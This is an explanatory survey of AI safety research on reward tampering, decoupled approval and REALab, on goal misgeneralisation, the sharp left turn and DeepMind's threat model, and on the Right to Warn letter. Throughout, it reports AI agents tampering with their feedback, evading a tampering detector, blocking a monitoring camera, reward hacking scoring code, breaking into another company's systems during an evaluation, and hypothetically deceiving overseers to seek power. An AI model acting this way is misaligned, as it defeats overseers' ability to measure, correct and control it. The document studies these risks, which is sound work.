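*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that works with standard deep learning. Instead of rewards, the agent receives a supervisor's approval score for each action, which accounts for the action's long-term consequences. The agent can then be myopic, meaning it picks the action with the highest approval now without planning for later scores. This alone does not prevent tampering, because training will reinforce an action that inflates its own score.

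Decoupled approval separates the two. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy π, performs one of them, a, and asks the supervisor about the other, q. Suppose the supervisor's true approval of q is δ(q), and performing a adds an error c(a) to the score that comes back. A policy-gradient method multiplies the score by ∇ log π(q), the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make q more likely. The expected update is:

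E[(δ(q) + c(a)) ∇ log π(q)] = E[δ(q) ∇ log π(q)] + E[c(a)] · E[∇ log π(q)]

The error term splits into a product because a and q are independent. The second factor is the average of ∇ log π(q) under the policy. It is zero because it equals the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, and that sum is always 1, so only the true approval remains. If the agent asks about the action it performs, so that q = a, the error term is E[c(a) ∇ log π(a)], which does not split and pushes the policy towards actions that inflate the score.

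Suppose a gridworld agent is equally likely to push a diamond, which has approval 1, or to step on a tile that adds 10 to the next score, which has approval 0. If it asks about the action it performs, the diamond scores 1 and the tile scores 10, so training favours the tile. With decoupling, the agent gets the extra 10 half the time, whichever action it asks about. The average score is then 6 for the diamond and 5 for the tile, so training favours the diamond.

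The derivation assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every action the agent might ask about. Uesato and colleagues thought this assumption too strong for many real settings. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that this kind of persuasion is good, which would raise the score of the action it had just performed. Uesato and colleagues also assumed that the supervisor's approval is accurate. Decoupling can make accurate approval harder to achieve, because the supervisor has to judge actions whose results nobody sees.

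### Experiments in REALab

To test such methods, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built REALab, a simulated 3D world in which an agent can physically interfere with its feedback. Ordinary simulators deliver rewards through a channel the agent cannot tamper with. In REALab, the distance between two blocks represents the feedback, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupts the feedback temporarily, and moving the other corrupts it permanently.

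In the main task, agents collected small apples worth 1 each and could unlock a door to a large apple worth 10 by standing on a sensor. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the value on the blocks ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
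| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards that it could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% probably reflects accidental bumps. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate. But myopic approval without decoupling already produced most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning. Myopic agents did not seek out the blocks, but they did throw blocks they came across on the way to the apples. Decoupling removed much of this opportunistic tampering.

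Directly penalising tampering failed. The team trained a neural network to recognise tampering and ended the episode when the network predicted that tampering was likely. The agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector.

The approval agents had an unusually good supervisor, a network trained on the true rewards. Human supervisors would know less, and their time is expensive, especially over the roughly 100 million steps these agents trained for. Most results were also averages of only two training runs. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for the claim about incentives than for the method being affordable in practice.

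### Do trained agents pursue reward?

Much of this analysis treats an agent as something that tries to maximise reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, rejected this view in *Reward is not the optimization target*. On Turner's account, reward strengthens the computations that make rewarded actions more likely, but need not become the agent's goal. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin learns to recognise rubbish and put it away. When it later works out that a button controls its reward, it has no particular reason to press the button, and may even avoid it, because pressing it would train the robot to care about something other than rubbish.

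Some algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to find the behaviour with the highest reward, but Turner argued that the guarantees require more exploration than any real-world agent could survive. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay's argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the world.

Kumar and Turner debated the point in a comment thread in 2022. Kumar restated Turner's position that feedback only shapes an AI's cognition, and that the AI's picture of the world might not even include the source of the feedback. He then set out the best reply to it, which was to ask what kind of cognition a lot of such shaping would produce. The argument was that if the optimiser works and can reach a mind that pursues positive feedback, it will find that mind, because such a mind scores best. Turner disagreed and pointed to people,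 who care somewhat about reward but do not generally organise their lives around it.

Kumar accepted that the argument might depend heavily on the condition "if your optimiser worked", and suggested that evolution could be a very weak optimiser compared with modern training. Turner answered that the right comparison is with how a human brain learns during its lifetime, which resembles reinforcement learning much more closely than evolution does.

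The REALab results count against the broadest version of Turner's claim. In the essay, an agent is a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward, regardless of its internal workings. The standard REALab agents came close to this, tampering in most episodes and collecting few apples. They used Q-learning, which Turner excluded in a later note, but the policy-gradient agent without decoupling also tampered three times as often as the agent trained on true rewards. However, the agents could reach the blocks throughout training, whereas Turner advised keeping the reward button away from an agent until it can foresee what pressing it would do. REALab did not test whether an agent that had never tampered in training would start later.

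Large language models sometimes interfere with their own grading. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described one case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Asked to write a fast program, OpenAI's o3 instead retrieved the answer the scoring system had already computed and interfered with the timing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation that August concluded that they seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Neither case settles the dispute with Turner, because a model can tamper either out of a habit that training rewarded or because it aims for a high score.

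DeepMind researchers have since developed the combination of myopia and approval further. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to optimise one step at a time, while an overseer's approval accounts for the longer term. In one of its gridworlds, an ordinary agent learned to tamper with its input by blocking the camera that monitored it, but the MONA agent did not. The method is aimed at schemes that take several steps and does not stop an agent from tampering when a single step is enough, which was also the weakness of REALab's myopic agents.

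### Discovering agents

Drawing a causal influence diagram requires already knowing which parts of a system make decisions and what they are trying to achieve. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues proposed a way to find this out by experiment. They defined an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

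A thermostat is an agent only if one includes the process that created it. If someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would work as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. The same usually applies to reinforcement learning, where the training process adapts to a new environment but a finished policy with frozen parameters does not.

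Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares that can step left or right. The squares are icy, so it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse steps right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 for stepping left. An experimenter then changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to stepping left, its choice of direction counts as a decision.

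A further experiment identifies the mouse's goal. The experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, such experiments recover the correct diagram.

The method also exposed a weakness in earlier diagrams. One represented a system that recommends content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The diagram showed no incentive to change those opinions, so an earlier analysis judged the design safe. But developers often build such models from data on past users' behaviour. If people's opinions responded differently to the content, the predictions would change, and so would the recommendations. Under the new definition, the system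 is therefore influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

Kenton and colleagues concluded that this kind of analysis is reliable only if nothing except the agents' decision rules adapts to how other parts of the system work. They listed the reward tampering paper among the applications this limitation affects, so its conclusions also depend on that assumption.

Their method can fail when several agents share a goal. In one example, a robot helps a person satisfy preferences that it has to infer from the person's behaviour. Because both are trying to satisfy the same preferences, the method attributes all their decisions to a single agent.

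## The sharp left turn, threat models and the Right to Warn letter

The designs against reward tampering were meant to work no matter how capable an agent became. In 2022, Kumar and others at DeepMind turned to the related worry that a well-aligned AI may not stay aligned as it becomes much more capable.

Soares argued that year that an AI will at some point start to perform well far outside its training, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but that its alignment will not carry over. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, which left humans with hunger and a sex drive. When humans later became able to reason about passing on genes, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms.

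Soares explained the asymmetry by saying that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, so they all push a system towards general competence, while nothing pushes its goals as strongly towards what its designers want. He added that a competent system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down, which works against any training to accept shutdown. He admitted that he was summarising this position more than arguing for it, and that it inconveniently implies current sceptics will probably see little new evidence before it is too late.

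### Nine arguments for and seven against

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had both made this claim, but Kumar thought neither had defended it in much detail. In June 2022 Kumar published nine arguments for the claim and seven against, collected with help from colleagues, and invited readers to improve them. The arguments are not necessarily Kumar's own views.

One argument for the claim is that reality corrects capabilities more reliably than training corrects values. If an AI has false beliefs about how a machine works, its plans will fail whatever anyone thinks of them, but if it has bad motives, training may not correct them as long as its behaviour looks good. The opposing argument is that developers also train models on data about human preferences, which corrects mistakes about values, and that better models will help developers produce better data.

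A commenter answered that such training corrects departures from the measured objective, and that an AI can also raise its ratings by deceiving the people who rate its answers. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, added that developers have to notice when their feedback is failing, and that the judgement they use to do so is itself a flawed measure. Another commenter was more hopeful, because AI systems could help people judge, and because people are inconsistent mainly in borderline cases. They would reliably say, for example, that they do not want to be killed. Preference data therefore seems to correct behaviour well when people can evaluate it, but much less well when the work is too difficult for them to check.

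A second pair of arguments is about simplicity. General intelligence may follow from a few simple principles, whereas doing what people want has no comparably short description. If training favours simple solutions, it will produce intelligence first. The opposing argument is that an aligned system needs only a pointer to human values, rather than a full description, and can use its general knowledge to work out the rest. Kumar's list gives the example of GPT-3, which cost millions of dollars to train but only thousands to adapt to summarising text.

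*Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) argues that models learn from data that already contain people's ethical judgements. It adds that a system unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and usually do fine, while a system unsure how the world works has to explore. The GPT-3 example shows that directing a model at a task can take little effort. But a model that seems correctly directed in familiar situations may be directed at something that only coincides with what people want in those situations.

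### Separating the claims

In August 2022 Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Kumar and Mary Phuong divided the sharp left turn into claims that people could assess separately. Claims 1a and 1b are optional, but would make the scenario more dangerous if true.

- Claim 1: An AI's capabilities generalise far, so it performs well in many domains without specific training for them.
- Claim 1a: Its capabilities in different domains all generalise at the same time.
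- Claim 1b: They do so in a sudden transition, not gradually.
- Claim 2: Alignment techniques that worked earlier fail during the transition.
- Claim 3: People cannot intervene, either because they do not notice in time or because they notice but cannot fix the alignment in time.

They also proposed mechanisms by which capabilities could generalise far. A system might do much of its learning outside the training process, just as human culture develops outside genetic evolution, and much faster. It might write documents to itself and build on them, or training might produce a general method of learning that replaces many narrow rules of thumb. If the system's memory keeps growing, alignment methods could appear to work until its knowledge passes a critical point.

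A sudden transition could come from a capability overhang, in which many skills improve gradually but one missing skill prevents the system from using them well. That skill might be situational awareness, meaning that the system understands that it is an AI and how its training and deployment work. Once it understands this, it can use the knowledge to plan and apply its existing skills far more effectively. The right input could have a similar effect. A few worked examples in a prompt can bring out abilities that a language model already has, and since this involves no further training, alignment methods that adjust the model during training cannot be applied at that point.

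### Aligning the model beforehand

In a November follow-up, Krakovna, Varma, Kumar and Rohin Shah described the plan they considered most promising for getting through a sharp left turn. Developers would find a model with beneficial goals before the transition and rely on it to preserve those goals. The model would have a reason to do so because a future version with different goals would not serve its present ones. The plan could then still work even if some alignment techniques failed during the transition.

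The model has to acquire good goals before situational awareness. If it understands its situation while its goals are still bad, it may behave well only to avoid correction, which is known as deceptive alignment. Developers would therefore restart the search whenever they detected bad goals or expected the model's capabilities to jump before it had good goals.

Finding such a model may be very hard. Deceptive models may greatly outnumber aligned ones, and the tools for inspecting neural networks operate at too low a level to identify complex goals. Even an aligned model might not notice subtle changes in its own goals, or foresee that a new way of thinking would alter them.

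The plan also requires the model to reflect on its goals before it becomes a powerful general planner. If those abilities develop together, as claim 1a suggests, the model cannot protect its goals when the transition begins. Krakovna and colleagues thought reflection would probably come first. For example, many people can predict that going to Las Vegas might make them gamblers without being good at planning in general.

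A commenter objected that the plan missed the main danger. A model could keep exactly the same goals and still stop doing what people want, because its goals had matched theirs only while its abilities were limited. Kumar agreed that the plan did not address this problem because it assumed an aligned model, and thought there was "a lot riding on" that model having beneficial goals. Krakovna replied that a model sufficiently committed to helping people would want their feedback on how to extend its goals to new circumstances. Another reader concluded that if people have to do most of the alignment work well before the transition, the idea of a sharp left turn may not affect many decisions.

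### An agent that follows the wrong guide

The commenter's objection describes a form of goal misgeneralisation, which Kumar had studied with several of the same colleagues. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent in a simulated 3D world that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at first. The agent receives a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and it can observe its rewards. In training, it often had a partner bot that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow the bot.

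At test time, the researchers replaced the partner with a bot that always used a wrong order. The agent kept following the bot and accumulating penalties, although it could have noticed them and started looking for the right order. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. The reward function had been correct throughout, but during training, following the partner and visiting the spheres in the right order led to the same behaviour, so the feedback did not determine which of the two the agent would learn.

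The agent still moved skilfully around obstacles, so this was a failure of its goal. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which they counted as a failure of capability. Their definition of a goal failure requires that the model could still achieve the intended goal in the new setting, or could quickly learn to, but behaves as if it were pursuing another.

Training with a wider variety of partners might fix this agent, but designers would have to anticipate every kind of variety that matters. Shah and colleagues also noted that they had designed many of their examples to show the problem, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. The agent with the wrong guide was an exception, since another team had trained it for research on learning from others. Its behavior supports one part of Soares's claim, that a system can stay competent in a new situation while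 no longer pursuing its intended goal, but does not test the other part, because the agent's abilities had not increased.

### The consensus threat model

With more capable systems, the same ambiguity could hide deception. Shah and colleagues compared an AI that does its task as intended with one that has some other goal but knows people may shut it down if it misbehaves. Both behave identically in training, so even a perfect reward function cannot determine which one the developers will get.

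This possibility is central to a threat model that Kumar and seven other DeepMind researchers published in November 2022. They developed it after surveying earlier accounts in Kenton, Shah and colleagues' *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022). In their consensus model, developers scale up deep learning and fine-tune the results with human feedback. A mixture of specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation then produces a system that plans towards a goal nobody intended. The system seeks power, because power is useful for almost any goal, and hides this from its overseers.

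One reader thought this story had more steps than it needed, because training on human ratings already rewards answers that deceive the raters. A system could therefore learn to deceive people without long-term plans or any desire for power. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still names a badly specified goal and goal misgeneralisation as the two general ways misaligned agents may arise.

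Krakovna later described the sharp left turn as a special case of the consensus model. Both involve capabilities generalising far (claim 1) and people failing to intervene (claim 3). The consensus model does not require capabilities to generalise simultaneously or suddenly. It probably requires only a weaker version of claim 2, in which alignment techniques fail on more powerful systems in some way, for instance because developers' tools do not detect deceptive reasoning, but need not be fundamentally unsuited to those systems. Evidence against a sudden jump would therefore weaken Soares's scenario but leave most of the consensus model in place.

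DeepMind's alignment team had also discussed Yudkowsky's list of arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, would lead to ruin. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) gives eight members' answers without naming them. Each row is sorted from agreement to disagreement, so readers cannot follow one person down a column or credit any answer to Kumar.

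The eight respondents broadly agreed that an AI's capabilities would extend beyond the tasks people wanted it for. The claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment was among the most controversial. One respondent mostly agreed but was hopeful because people can extend their own values to new situations. Another, answering a different question, thought a sharp left turn was not that likely. The survey did not separate whether an argument was true from whether it made catastrophe more likely. People often agreed with an argument but disagreed about how much it mattered.

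### Has there been a sudden jump?

Much of the case for a sudden transition rests on human evolution. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that the jump in human capabilities happened for reasons specific to evolution. An animal learns a huge amount in its lifetime, but nearly all of it is lost when the animal dies, and only small genetic changes pass to the next generation. Once humans could pass on knowledge through culture, they stopped losing most of what each generation learned. In Pope's view, AI training doesn't waste learning on a comparable scale, so a simple trick could not produce a similar jump by preserving it.

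Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also considered evolution a poor analogy, but thought a better one still gave grounds for concern. In that analogy, as *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* retells it, an intelligent designer called Ev sets up humanity's starting conditions and then leaves for 100,000 years. On this view, the danger depends on how long a system learns without close supervision. Byrnes accepted that sharp-left-turn problems would disappear if AIs always had much the same concepts and powers as their supervisors and the supervisors continually realigned them, but found that assumption dubious.

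Byrnes thought the kind of learning that matters combines generating new ideas, selecting the good ones and accumulating them without limit. Byrnes also thought that publicly available models in early 2025 did not have this combination to any significant degree. If so, the absence of a sharp left turn by then would be weak evidence against a later one.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) rated the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. In METR's original version of this measure, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's update added much longer tasks and found some capabilities still improving exponentially. This progress is very fast, but it is a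 continuing trend and not a sudden break, so the evidence to date counts against claim 1b.

Progress has also been uneven, which counts against claim 1a. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America also reported. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration that seems to coincide with the release of reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

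The strongest recent evidence for a coming jump is that AI now speeds up its own development. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing.

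Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took this as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Research has doubled in speed without running short of computing power for experiments, but a shortage could still come later. The doubling also does not show how much of the work AI does unsupervised, which matters most on Byrnes's account. Even a gradual acceleration could leave people too little time to respond, so claim 3 does not depend on a sudden jump.

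Claim 2 is harder to test, because that requires a technique that worked and then stopped working when a system became much more capable. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 showed that existing safeguards can fail, but not that a leap in ability had disabled a safeguard that used to work. Shah told Robert Wiblin in an interview that developers will probably see most problems coming. He argued that training by trial and error on tasks lasting a week at most should teach models to seek short-term reward rather than pursue ambitious long-term goals. He still saw some risk when AIs first become powerful enough to take over. Developers cannot safely observe in advance how a system would behave with that opportunity, and gradual progress does less to remove this problem than the other parts of claim 2.

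### The Right to Warn letter

Outsiders can assess these claims only as far as AI companies share what they know. When METR assessed Anthropic, it could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

Kumar had already joined a public call for more openness in June 2024. The Right to Warn letter argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, know much that the public does not about their systems' dangers, and have only weak obligations to share it. Hilton and colleagues wrote that employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because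 they focus on illegal activity and many AI risks were not yet regulated. The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, or retaliate by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
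3. They would let current and former employees raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Under the fourth principle, once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees would use it first. Until then, they would remain free to go to the public.

Thirteen people signed the Right to Warn letter, six of them anonymously. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Kumar and Neel Nanda, who was then at Google DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

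Companies and lawmakers have since met some of these demands. OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against employees responsible for managing safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to managers or the authorities. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report such dangers anonymously within the company. The law is narrower than the letter's proposals because it covers only some employees and does not protect them if they tell the public.

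### Consent and unequal power

A month after the letter, Kumar (2024) asked in *Consent across power differentials* how to respect the wishes of someone over whom one has a great deal of control. The problem can remain even when the more powerful party means well, because that party can influence any sign that the other person agrees, including by accident.

Kumar's example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel, say and choose in each of several environments. The babysitter therefore chooses what the child will say they want by choosing the environment. Asking the child's permission does not solve this, because the babysitter can predict the answer to each way of asking. This kind of power can come from greater intelligence, speed or private knowledge, or from physical force or the support of others. Kumar saw the same difficulty in how people treat animals,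 people with cognitive disabilities and future generations.

Kumar thought a single agreement at the start is not enough, because people need chances to object, change their minds and discover things they could not have foreseen. The only true solution might be to remove the inequality of power as far as possible and make decisions jointly, though Kumar doubted that anyone could remove it completely. Kumar also considered that preferences might be too indefinite to be what we should respect, and tentatively suggested continuing dialogue within an inclusive community. In a later exchange, Kumar was wary of the idea that less capable beings are owed care instead of a say in what happens to them, because it invites paternalism. Another commenter viewed paternalism more favourably, especially in raising children and animals, and thought people should not try to remove the difference in power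 in such cases.
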